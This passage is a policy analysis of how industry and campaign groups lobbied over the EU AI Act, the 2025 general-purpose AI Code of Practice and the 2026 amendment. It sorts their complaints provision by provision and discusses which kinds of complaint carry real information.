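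The timing of the meetings does not show that they changed the law. Members of the European Parliament held the most meetings with lobbyists, 67, in March 2023, when the Parliament's negotiators proposed strict duties for general-purpose AI. Lobbyists may have persuaded members to soften that proposal, or the proposal may have attracted lobbyists. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) goes further and calls a change of position by France, Germany and Italy "the result of Big Tech's intense lobbying". Its evidence is that chief executives had visited Europe and that industry had most of the meetings.

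### Which systems are high-risk

The Commission's 2021 draft treated every AI system for a listed use as high-risk (European Parliament, 2024). A program that converted CVs into a standard format might therefore have faced the same duties as one that rejected applicants.

Companies wanted exemptions and the right to assess their own systems. Uber told the Commission that it was "problematic" to treat all AI used in employment as high-risk instead of assessing each case. OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper in September 2022, which Time magazine later obtained. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that the company wanted exemptions for tasks such as drafting job descriptions or writing exam questions for a person to choose from. Campaigners wanted such uses to remain automatically high-risk.

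The Council partly accommodated industry. It exempted systems whose output is "purely accessory" to a decision and gave the Commission a year to define the term, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022). It also eased many of the duties on high-risk systems, according to eucrim's *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*. A week before the Council agreed this text, BusinessEurope (2022) congratulated it on the compromise but still called the high-risk category too wide.

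The Parliament exempted listed systems that posed no significant risk of harm, but required companies claiming the exemption to notify the authorities, who had three months to object. A company that wrongly claimed the exemption and started selling before the three months ended could be fined. Microsoft welcomed the exemption but opposed the notification requirement, arguing that the authorities lacked the resources to handle notifications and that companies should show their assessments only on request.

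During the trilogue, the Commission suggested conditions under which a company could exempt its own system. More than a hundred civil society groups called this a "dangerous loophole", since companies would decide whether the law applied to them. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that the Parliament's legal service had condemned the idea in a legal opinion. Schmalenberger (2023) asked to see the opinion, and the Parliament replied that the service had written only an informal paper (*The EU Parliament's legal office opinion on high-risk classification 'filters'*). The campaigners had overstated the paper's status but not its criticism. The leading members kept the exemption anyway (Digital Watch, *MEPs forge ahead with high-risk AI classification despite legal concerns*).

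The final rule, on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk if it does at least one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment that falls under a listed use.

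A system that profiles people is always high-risk. A company that claims the exemption must record its reasons and register the system, but it doesn't have to wait for a reply. The authorities see the full assessment only if they ask for it.

Lawmakers moved this part of the law towards industry twice, when they created the exemption and when they dropped the three-month check. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now told Time that an exemption added after OpenAI's paper "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". That is consistent with OpenAI having influenced the text, but other companies had made similar requests, and lawmakers might have wanted to exempt a program that reformats CVs even without lobbying. Microsoft's concern about resources was also reasonable, since the authorities that enforce the GDPR have struggled with their caseload. The register is a sensible substitute for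 the check because it tells the authorities who has claimed an exemption without obliging them to answer every company, though its value depends on whether they look at it. In 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines that could make the exemption narrower than many companies expect, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026).

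### Duties for general-purpose models

The 2021 draft had no separate rules for models that can do many tasks. In June 2022 OpenAI staff told Commission officials that they feared such models would count as high-risk by default. In a September paper, OpenAI conceded that customers could use GPT-3 for high-risk purposes but argued that the model itself was not high-risk. Google and Microsoft also wanted the heaviest duties to fall on companies that apply a model to a risky task.

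In December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT, the Council decided to extend some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems. It left the Commission to specify those duties later (Technology's Legal Edge, *A new approach to regulating AI*, 2022). BusinessEurope objected that broad rules for such systems contradicted the law's risk-based approach.

In March 2023 the Parliament's lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classifying as high-risk any system that writes complex text without human oversight. Axel Voss, a centre-right member, replied that this would cover many harmless activities. By June the Parliament had settled instead on separate duties for what it called foundation models. Their makers would have to deal with foreseeable risks. Makers of models that generate content would also have to disclose that the content came from AI and summarise the copyrighted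 material used in training.

Both sides attacked this text. Sarah Chander of EDRi, the digital rights network, said that it covered general-purpose systems much less broadly than the Parliament's earlier work. About 150 European business executives signed an open letter warning of disproportionate costs, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU, though he soon withdrew the remark. Researchers at Stanford University found that the leading companies largely didn't meet the proposed requirements, especially on copyright and energy use. The requirements would therefore have forced companies to change their practices, which explains their objections but doesn't show whether the change was worth the cost.

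During the trilogue, Meta sent governments a 134-page document modelled on the negotiators' working papers, with the Commission's, the Parliament's and the Council's versions in three columns and Meta's preferred wording in a fourth. Microsoft revised its position on 13 October 2023 to suit a plan for stricter rules on the most capable models, four days before the press reported that plan. Corporate Europe Observatory infers that Microsoft had inside information about the closed talks.

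On 18 November France, Germany and Italy proposed to replace the legal duties with a code of conduct. Companies would face sanctions only after repeated breaches, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Corporate Europe Observatory blamed American companies for the proposal, while Verfassungsblog (2023) blamed pressure from Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral and had helped to organise the executives' letter. The governments also hoped that European companies would catch up with American ones. All three explanations may be partly true, and the count of meetings doesn't show how much each one mattered.

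The final law gave companies and governments some of what they had requested:

| Request | Who made it | In the final law? |
|---|---|---|
| Don't treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default | OpenAI, Microsoft, Google | Yes |
| Let companies test models without independent experts | Microsoft | Yes |
| Apply duties only to the most capable models | Microsoft | Partly: other models have lighter duties |
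| Drop reports on environmental impact | Google, Meta | Partly: makers must document energy use |
| Drop the disclosure of copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft | No: makers must publish a summary |
| Reject stricter duties for the most advanced models | Google | No |
| Replace legal duties with a code of conduct | France, Germany, Italy | No, although a voluntary code helps companies comply |

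Google and Microsoft had excellent access throughout but won some of these points and lost others, probably in part because they faced stronger opponents on copyright. Publishers and authors' societies are organised, have money at stake and wanted the disclosure rule, which IAPP recorded them welcoming in March 2024. No comparable industry stood to gain from independent testing. Overall, industry did worse than under the 2021 draft, which had no such duties, but much better than under the plan of March 2023.

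### Live facial recognition by the police

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of wanted or missing people. The Commission's draft banned the police from using it in public places, with exceptions that each member state could choose whether to allow. The Council kept the exceptions. The Parliament removed them and extended the ban to everyone, as campaigners had wanted. The final law restored them in a slightly narrower form, as the European Parliament's summary of the adopted text shows:

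| Police use | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding victims | Specific potential victims of crime, including missing children | Banned | Victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and missing people |
| Preventing attacks | Imminent threats to life, or terrorist attacks | Banned | Imminent threats to life, or genuine threats of terrorist attacks |
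| Finding suspects | Listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years | Banned | Listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years |

The police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use the technology. Campaigners therefore gained a little over the Commission's draft but lost nearly everything the Parliament had added.

Companies had little to do with this result. BusinessEurope's statement on the Council's text covered the definition of AI, high-risk systems and general-purpose models, but did not mention facial recognition. The campaigners' main opponents were national governments, which negotiate in the Council and wanted to keep the technology available to their police. The governments also secured an exemption from the whole Act for AI they use solely for national security. Counting corporate meetings would miss this influence.

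### The reactions, provision by provision

In *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act* (2023), Meyer wrote that tech lobbyists and rights activists alike were "pretty dissatisfied" with the December deal. The balance argument relies on this kind of evidence. The next table sorts the statements he collected by subject and adds the more detailed verdict in *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), which Amnesty International wrote with EDRi, Access Now and other groups.

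| Subject | Industry groups | Campaign groups |
|---|---|---|
| Option to show that a system is not high-risk | CCIA welcomed it | Amnesty and others said that it let companies regulate themselves |
| Live facial recognition | No complaint | EDRi and Amnesty said that the EU was making it legal for the first time |
| AI used by police and migration authorities | No complaint | EDRi and Amnesty objected to exemptions, including from public registration |
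| Emotion recognition outside work and education | No complaint | BEUC and Amnesty wanted tighter limits |
| Virtual assistants | No specific complaint | BEUC called them "basically unregulated" |
| Overall cost and speed of lawmaking | CCIA predicted slower innovation and an exodus of companies; ITIF wanted a pause | No complaint |

CCIA, whose members include Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple, complained of "stringent obligations" in general. ITIF, a Washington think tank that receives money from several of the same companies, thought lawmakers should have waited until they understood AI better. But Jeannette Gorzala of the European AI Forum, which represents AI entrepreneurs, said the provisions for smaller companies would strengthen European start-ups. By the time the Parliament approved the final text in March 2024, most of the industry statements that IAPP collected were either favourable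 or about how to comply.

The two sides were thus mostly complaining about different things. If CCIA was right, lawmakers should have reduced the duties on companies, and if EDRi was right, they should have removed the exceptions for the police. They could have done both, and neither change would have made the other less necessary. Setting one complaint against the other therefore doesn't show that the law is about right, because CCIA's concerned the cost of paperwork for software companies and EDRi's concerned the freedom of people walking past a camera.

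Industry and campaigners disagreed about the same article, the high-risk exemption, but only campaigners complained. CCIA's approval suggests that the final text was closer to what industry wanted than to what campaigners wanted. That doesn't show that the exemption is too generous, because the original rule may have been too strict.

The rules for general-purpose models come closest to fitting the balance argument, since both sides attacked the Parliament's version in June 2023. But Chander mainly objected that it covered too few systems, while the executives objected to the cost and liability for the companies it did cover. Both complaints could be right, since a rule can cover too few models and still demand too much paperwork from each one.

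Amnesty and its partners also credited themselves with persuading lawmakers to require some users of high-risk systems to assess the systems' effect on fundamental rights, and they welcomed the rule that high-risk systems must be accessible to people with disabilities. This praise for particular articles is more informative than the groups' general verdict, as is CCIA's praise for the high-risk exemption.

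## The AI Act from 2025: the Code of Practice and the 2026 amendment

The AI Act kept changing after lawmakers adopted it, so we can check whether the complaints changed with it. If complaints from both sides track how well a rule is set, they should change when the rule becomes much stricter or looser. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models went through four versions before the Commission published it in July 2025, and lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026. The technology association CCIA commented on the December 2023 deal, the Code and the amendment, while the campaign groups EDRi and BEUC commented on the deal and the amendment.

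### What moved between the drafts

Every maker of a general-purpose model must document it and respect EU copyright law. Makers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, must also assess and reduce that risk. The Code details these duties in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Thirteen scientists led the drafting, which began in September 2024 and involved about 1,000 participants, according to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025).

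The first draft of the Code listed six systemic risks, and the second split them into two tiers (Torchio and Goodger, 2025, *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*). Companies would have had to assess the risks in the upper tier, such as nuclear risks and a loss of human oversight, but could choose whether to consider those in the lower tier, such as harm to fundamental rights. Google and Microsoft then asked, in identical words, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be moved to the lower tier, according to lobbying papers described in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The third draft made that change. The companies had some grounds for their request, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and much simpler software can also discriminate. Campaigners objected, and eight current and former members of the European Parliament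 wrote to the Commission to express "great concern". The final text abolished the tiers and named harm to fundamental rights as a possible systemic risk, but Torchio and Goodger want the Commission to add discrimination explicitly.

Industry won a concession on outside evaluation and then lost much of it. Companies feared that compulsory testing by independent experts would amount to a licensing system. According to CSIS, the second draft limited such tests to leftover cases and stated that they were not a "de facto preapproval". Groups worried about catastrophic risks still wanted compulsory tests, as did Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. The final Code requires outside evaluation of new models with systemic risk, unless a model is about as safe as one that already complies. Evaluators also get free access to the most capable versions. Microsoft had secured a right in the Act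 to test its own models, so signatories accepted more on this point than the law requires.

Copyright caused the fiercest argument. BusinessEurope told a Swedish ministry that the copyright chapter was "make or break". Early drafts would have made companies check whether datasets they obtained from others contained unlawfully copied work, and Google and Microsoft complained that this reversed the burden of proof. The third draft replaced the check with a promise to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". The final Code bars signatories from getting round paywalls and requires them to keep their web crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically, away from piracy sites. Torchio and Goodger object that these limits cover only crawling, and not data that a company gathers in other ways, for instance from its own users.

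The last round also removed protection for whistleblowers. The final text was more favorable to the companies than the early drafts on copyright and whistleblowing, but less favorable on outside evaluation. On fundamental rights, the companies won substantial concessions and later lost some of them.

### Who could reach the drafters

In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" the companies that develop models. It was right by headcount, since CSIS put industry's share of the participants at roughly 20%. But the companies had better access. The expert chairs held special workshops for model makers, and nearly half of those invited were American companies. About 350 other organisations could not attend and, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, never received the minutes. In the general meetings, participants sent in questions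 beforehand and voted for their favourites, and officials normally considered the top ten. Campaigners got a workshop of their own only after the third draft, when organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

One argument for the special workshops is that companies know best which tests are feasible. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) calls the arrangement understandable, although Uuk's own organisation, the Future of Life Institute, could not attend. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought it might be a compromise, because the Act did not oblige the Commission to include campaigners at all. But nobody at the workshops had a motive to correct a company that exaggerated the difficulty of a test.

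Corporate Europe Observatory also found that the three outside organisations helping to run the process had links with the industry. One had won an award as a Microsoft partner, another belonged to the consulting firm Accenture, and the third, a think tank, had the largest technology companies as paying members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the group that such links do not automatically create a conflict of interest. But the consultants summarised written comments for the drafters, and so had some influence over what the drafters noticed.

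The companies' strongest advantage was that the Code was voluntary. The Commission wanted their signatures, and one campaigner told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters would give companies "enough to get them to sign". Campaigners could only threaten to leave the process. Reporters Without Borders left, while others stayed because they feared the text would be weaker without them. In June 2025 Nemitz and Oueslati urged the Commission to use a power in the Act to make the Code generally valid even if companies refused to sign. The 2026 amendment removed that power.

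Governments pressed too. In April 2025 the United States mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter calling the Code excessively burdensome.

### The same objections to each version

Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and Google and Microsoft told governments that it went beyond the Act. Campaigners objected to the same draft because it made some risks optional. The third draft gave the companies much of what they had asked for on discrimination and copyright, and Torchio and Goodger describe a backlash against it on several fronts. On 30 June 2025, 33 founders and investors complained that the Code was unfinished. Three days later, 46 chief executives asked the Commission to suspend the duties on general-purpose models and high-risk systems for two years. Caroli and Uuk point out that the drafters had substantially weakened the Code by then.

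When the Commission published the final version on 10 July, IAPP summed up its history as "complaints on both sides of the regulatory aisle". CCIA's Boniface de Champris said the text was too prescriptive and still went beyond the scope of the Act, the same complaints companies had made about the second draft. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said that model makers had won "important concessions". He and four other members also protested that the Commission had allowed late cuts to provisions on public transparency and risk assessment. They asked why most companies had reportedly seen the full final draft when the Parliament had not.

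The detailed comments changed more than the general ones. De Champris conceded that the drafters had streamlined the safety measures, but said that the rules on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse. Benifei credited the Parliament with saving important provisions on copyright and fundamental rights. The headline verdicts, "too prescriptive" and "too deferential", did not show how the text had changed since January.

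### Who signed

By 6 August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the Code. Google had committed to signing, but warned that the Code risked slowing AI development in Europe, according to Chatham House. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs said that the Code would "throttle" the development of the most advanced models in Europe. Torchio and Goodger reported in September that most Western model makers supported the Code and that only one of the largest had refused.

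A signature is a commitment, so it is better evidence of a company's view of the Code than a press statement. If Google had believed the Code would make its European business unworkable, it would probably have stayed out. But signing shows only that a company prefers the Code to the alternative, which is to obey the Act anyway and persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough. Signatories get less paperwork and, for the first year, more lenient treatment. Suppose following the Code costs a company €5 million a year and proving compliance another way costs €8 million. The company will sign whether the public gains €1 million or €50 million from the duties.

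Meta announced in February 2025, months before the final text existed, that it would not sign, so its refusal is weaker evidence about that text than it looks. Nemitz and Oueslati suggest that some companies refused to sign partly to show support for an American government hostile to European digital rules.

They also describe how companies habitually complain about a rule and then comply with it. Google first claimed that it could not handle requests under the right to be forgotten, but it now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. Carmakers have called emission limits impossible and met them shortly afterwards. Such cases give reason to doubt companies that call a rule impossible to follow. They don't show that the rules were worth their cost, since a company can comply with a wasteful rule.

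The most informative statement from industry came from the Frontier Model Forum, an association set up by the leading developers. It acknowledged in early 2025 that the Code largely matched the industry's best practice, as Caroli and Uuk report. Companies had an incentive to describe the Code as a heavy burden, so this admission from their own association suggests that the extra cost was modest for firms already following that practice. Campaigners can also fairly ask how much protection a code adds if it mostly describes what careful companies already do.

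### Reopening the Act

The Commission proposed to amend the Act on 19 November 2025, nine months before its duties on high-risk systems were due to begin. Its main reason was that the technical standards were late. These are detailed specifications written by two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, and a company that follows a published standard is presumed to comply with the law. In May 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025. It later extended the deadline to August 2025, and the two bodies missed both dates, according to the European Parliament's research service. Many member states were also slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

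Negotiators expected a deal in April 2026, but the talks collapsed after 12 hours. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the collapse to a dispute over AI inside products that already have their own safety laws. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had argued that too much regulation was holding back industrial AI. In the early hours of 7 May, the negotiators agreed that machinery would leave the Act's main system of duties, while medical devices and toys would stay. The Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release, and the Council followed on 29 June. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original duties would have started.

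The postponement gives high-risk systems for listed uses 16 more months, until 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products another year, until 2 August 2028. Its effects will last longer, because a company that lawfully sells a system before the deadline can go on selling the same design afterwards without meeting the duties, according to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Hiring software that reaches the market in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years if its maker does not change the design significantly.

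For machinery, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery law, to apply by August 2028. Whether workers lose protection depends on what the Commission writes. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas the 2024 text required them to ensure it.

Lawmakers tightened the Act in one respect. From 2 December 2026, it bans "nudifier" apps, which make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for these purposes. It also covers other systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material if their makers have not taken reasonable precautions. BEUC's *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026) calls this an overdue response to the scandal over Grok, the xAI chatbot, which people had used to make thousands of sexualised images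 of women and children.

### Reactions to the amendment

CCIA Europe's *AI Omnibus* (2026) welcomed the delay but called it "the bare minimum". The association was disappointed that lawmakers had kept the public register of systems that companies exempt from the high-risk category and had refused a 12-month grace period for labelling AI-generated content. DIGITALEUROPE, another trade association, applauded the exemption for machinery and regretted the lack of one for medical devices, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026). BusinessEurope complained about the EU's wider campaign to cut red tape, which its representative Martynas Barysas described as "drowning in the inertia" of working-level talks. The Next Web's *Europe torched its own rulebook to please business* reports this remark and also that some firms want five to ten years without further changes.

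BEUC's *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026) warned that the Commission's new power to limit the Act's duties where product safety laws offer equal protection could lead to more deregulation. BEUC also welcomed several outcomes, including the decision to keep toys and medical devices under the Act. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* asked lawmakers to reject the whole agreement, as did Amnesty International and other groups in a joint statement. EDRi argued that companies would learn to treat the period before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it. Trade unions had joined campaigners in November 2025 in condemning the leaked Omnibus proposals. After the deal, EDRi pointed out, on workers' behalf, that machine safety rules were not designed for AI that can set the pace of work, allocate tasks and monitor staff.

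Academics also disagreed. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) writes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". Philip Haynes, an emeritus professor of public policy, writes in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* that the amendment delivered what the business lobby wanted. He cites two other academics, Oleart and Moleón, who are concerned about the changes.

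Sorted by provision, the reactions are less symmetrical than the headlines:

| Provision | What lawmakers did | Industry groups | Campaign groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties | Postponed them | CCIA Europe welcomed it | BEUC and EDRi objected |
| Machinery | Moved it to its own safety law | DIGITALEUROPE welcomed it | BEUC and EDRi objected |
| Medical devices | Kept them under the Act | DIGITALEUROPE objected | BEUC welcomed it |
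| Register of exempted systems | Kept it, with shorter entries | CCIA Europe wanted to abolish it | BEUC and EDRi were glad it survived but objected to the shorter entries |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Gave systems already on sale four more months | CCIA Europe wanted 12 | BEUC objected to the delay but was glad it was short |
| "Nudifier" ban | Added it | No complaint from CCIA Europe | BEUC welcomed it; EDRi objected to adding it in this way |

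Both sides were unhappy with the register. The Commission wanted to abolish the duty to register, campaigners wanted to keep it unchanged, and lawmakers chose something in between. According to Matheson's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act*, companies no longer have to enter a system's status or a copy of any certificate. These changes look like small losses for the public and small savings for companies, but an observer has to look at the form to see that.

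### Three moments compared

Three texts now allow a comparison over two and a half years:

| Moment | Direction of the change | Industry's complaint | Campaigners' complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 deal | Stricter than the 2021 draft on general-purpose models, looser on high-risk systems | Strict duties will slow innovation and drive companies away | Companies can exempt their own systems, and police can use live facial recognition |
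| Final Code, July 2025 | Looser than the early drafts on copyright and whistleblowers, with outside evaluation kept | Too prescriptive, and beyond the Act | Drafters deferred to the companies |
| Amendment, July 2026 | Looser on deadlines, machinery and registration, with one new ban | Too little simplification | A rollback of safeguards before they had even applied |

The rules for high-risk systems became looser in 2026, but industry still called them too strict and campaigners still called them too weak. A commentator using the balance argument could have called the Act well set in both 2023 and 2026. Yet the earlier version would have imposed full duties on makers of hiring software from August 2026 to December 2027, a period in which the later version imposes none. Both versions could be right only if something other than the complaints had changed in the meantime.

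This is what one would expect if both versions lie between the two groups' ideal points. General verdicts such as "too strict" and "too weak" seem to stay the same after changes of the size EU lawmakers make in practice.

A defender of the balance argument could reply that the strength of the complaints changed as expected when the law moved towards industry. In 2024 Amnesty, EDRi and their partners criticised the Act but listed some successes, and in 2026 they asked lawmakers to vote the amendment down. CCIA went from predicting an exodus of companies to accepting a delay as the minimum. But part of the difference comes from what rejection would have meant each time. Rejecting the 2024 Act would have left campaigners with no law, while rejecting the amendment would have kept the stricter Act, so a group that was equally unhappy both times could have called for rejection only in 2026. Even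 a perfect measure of their anger would show only that the law had become looser, which is already clear from its text.

The missing standards are a more serious objection. Suppose that the high-risk duties prevent €6 million of harm a year in some industry, and that complying costs companies €4 million with standards and €9 million without them, because every firm then has to work out for itself what the law requires. Starting in August 2026 would have been sensible if the standards had arrived, but not without them. The original date and the new one could therefore both have been well chosen, and the persistence of complaints would not be evidence against the balance argument.

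Late standards are a good explanation for the delay. The first, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, and CEN and CENELEC were still working on the rest, according to the Parliament's research service. EDRi replies that the Commission should have sped up the standards instead of reopening the law, but that would not have made them ready by August. Late standards are a weaker reason for moving machinery out of the Act or shortening entries in the register. The evidence for the delay also comes from missed deadlines, which an observer could not have inferred from the complaints. Industry and campaigners were already making much the same complaints in December 2023, more than a year before the standards were due.

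Complaints from industry and its allies continued after the amendment became law. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026), and Raposo's criticism of overregulation appeared a month later.

The last objection is that there are only three cases. In the earlier example, 62.5% of badly set rules drew complaints from both sides. Even if all three texts were badly set, and the reactions to them were independent, the chance that all three would draw such complaints would be 0.625³, or about 24%, so the pattern could easily arise by luck. The reactions were not independent, though, because many of the same organisations were reacting to versions of one law, and an association that has once called it unworkable has reason to say so again.

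The three moments also cover only a limited range of strictness, so they can't show that both sides would keep complaining if lawmakers abolished the high-risk duties. Colorado came closer to doing that with its narrower law, which the state's Chamber of Commerce supported. Industry opposition can evidently fade when a rule is loose enough, so continued industry complaints about the AI Act are a sign that it still requires something of companies.

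## How to get information from complaints

General complaints that the AI Act was "too strict" or "too weak" hardly changed while lawmakers rewrote it, because a group can say this about almost any rule. But many complaints also include details that would be difficult or expensive to make up, and officials can learn something about the rule from those details.

### What is hard to fake

A factual claim is harder to fake than displeasure because opponents can check it. In *EU rules on AI lack punch to sufficiently protect consumers* (2023), BEUC called the December 2023 deal on the AI Act "underwhelming", which nobody could refute. It also complained that no independent third party would have to audit models like the one behind ChatGPT, which anyone could check against the text and which was correct. That complaint doesn't settle whether compulsory audits would be worth their cost, but it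 gives lawmakers that specific question to answer.

Concessions are informative because they weaken the speaker's case. Suppose a trade association admits that 20% of the cheap duties are cheap, mistakenly says the same of 2% of the expensive ones, and calls all the others too expensive. Its complaint about a duty multiplies the odds that the duty is expensive by only about 1.2 (98/80), whereas its admission that a duty is cheap multiplies the odds that it is cheap by 10 (20/2). BEUC made such a concession when it said that consumers would be able to go to court as a group if an AI system caused mass harm. Praise counts as a concession only if it weakens the speaker's case. KIBV (2026), the German AI industry association, welcomed a plan for an EU-level regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can test products, but its members would benefit from the sandbox.

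Trade associations and campaign coalitions like to appear united, so a public split within one of them is usually real. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews with companies and civil society groups about the AI Act and a workshop with 15 participants. Two themes in the answers were that the Act burdens small firms disproportionately and that compliance can be a competitive advantage. Fifteen interviews can't show how common either view is. But if both exist, the industry's real disagreement may be about costs to small firms, and lawmakers could help those firms without cutting the duties for everyone.

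A group that proposes alternative wording shows what it would accept, and others can estimate the cost of the proposal or look for loopholes in it. ECNL (2022), a European non-profit organisation that works on civil society law, drafted amendments under which companies would assess the effects of far more AI systems, with a short checklist for those that are not high-risk. KIBV wanted companies that had already assessed a system under the GDPR to be able to reuse that work in the AI Act's fundamental rights assessment. The two proposals are compatible as legal text, so lawmakers could adopt both, even though the slogans "more assessments" and "less paperwork" contradict each other.

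Actions are the hardest evidence to fake. Suppose a company earns €10 million a year from selling AI in Europe. It can threaten to leave whether a rule costs it €1 million or €15 million a year, but it gains by leaving only in the second case. For the same reason, it is informative when a company signs a voluntary code it had called unworkable. A company that sues must pay lawyers and put its claims to a judge who can test them. But actions don't show what the public gains from a rule, and a rich company can afford a weak lawsuit more easily than a campaign group can afford a strong one.

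### Four complaints about the AI Act

Some critics complained that the Act would drive AI companies out of Europe. CCIA predicted an exodus after the December 2023 deal, and Sam Altman had said that OpenAI might leave. But the Act binds anyone who sells into the EU, so a company that moved its head office abroad would still have to give up its European customers to escape it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead signed the Code of Practice, which would make little sense if they planned to leave.

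The predicted exodus of leading developers has not happened, but Europeans may still get fewer high-risk products. People who spoke to Hacker and colleagues described companies avoiding AI or high-risk products, longer development times and sceptical investors. The study had support from the German AI industry association and did not measure how much business Europe is losing. The high-risk duties don't begin until December 2027, so their full effect isn't visible yet. Researchers could test whether Europeans are getting fewer products by counting those that companies sell in the United States but withhold from the EU. In February 2025, BEUC predicted the opposite, that consumer protection would help people take up AI, and this is also untested.

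BEUC complained that virtual assistants would be "basically unregulated". It was right that the Act's heaviest duties would miss most assistants. The Commission had expected those duties to cover only 5% to 15% of AI systems, according to EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024). But other rules do apply. Since 2 August 2026 people have had a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system, according to SAIG's timeline. The company that makes the underlying model has its own duties. Since 2 December the ban on "nudifier" systems has also covered assistants whose makers fail to take reasonable precautions. The 2026 amendment made the Commission's AI Office responsible for supervising most assistants whose maker also built the model, as the European Parliament and Council of the EU explain in its preamble.

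The phrase was an exaggeration in 2023 and is plainly wrong now. It would have been correct then, and still is, to complain more narrowly that an assistant outside the listed uses doesn't have to pass the checks that high-risk systems face. Consumers also have no general right to reach a person instead of a chatbot, a gap that Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* describes.

BEUC had put AI toys in the same category as assistants. In March 2026, its *Narrowed AI Act scope risks fragmentation and leaves major consumer risks unaddressed* warned that the Parliament's version of the amendment could take toys out of the Act's direct scope, which implies that they were in it. Lawmakers kept toys in scope but narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude functions that only assist users or add convenience, so a toy's chat feature may still escape the high-risk duties.

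Companies that wanted a delay argued that complying with the high-risk duties was impossible without technical standards. The law doesn't require anyone to use the standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that following a standard creates a presumption of compliance only after the Commission has reviewed it and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

The claim of impossibility was therefore false, but the standards were indeed missing, as anyone could check. No standard had legal effect on 2 August 2026, when the duties were originally due to begin. The first gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, gives a publication date in January 2027. Civil society groups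 also told Hacker and colleagues that they wanted harmonised standards and timely guidance, so the two camps agreed on this point. Lawmakers accepted that starting on time would have risked a significant increase in costs.

The complaint justified a delay, though not necessarily one of 16 months. If the cybersecurity standard appears on schedule, companies will have almost 11 months to apply it. To speed up the standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft could skip its formal vote if the public consultation went well, and that they would deal with comments from the consultation in the next version. Companies may therefore get the standards sooner but with known flaws.

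In December 2023 EDRi complained that the EU had "taken steps to legalise" live facial recognition. Article 5 of the Act bans police from using it in public places, except to find victims, prevent attacks or find suspects. A member state "may decide" to allow some or all of these exceptions, and the European Commission confirms in its guidelines that national law must provide the legal basis. Without such a law, the police can't use the technology for any of the three purposes. Countries may be stricter than the Act but not more permissive.

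The Act alone therefore legalised nothing. EDRi came close to conceding this in its 2024 guide for activists, which called the ban in principle "a win". But EDRi also pointed out that no EU country had explicitly allowed the practice before, and warned that the exceptions could make it legitimate. That has started to happen. Sweden has let its police use live facial recognition since 1 July 2026, according to the Riksdag's *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*. They need a permit from a prosecutor or court, but in urgent cases they can start first and apply within 24 hours.

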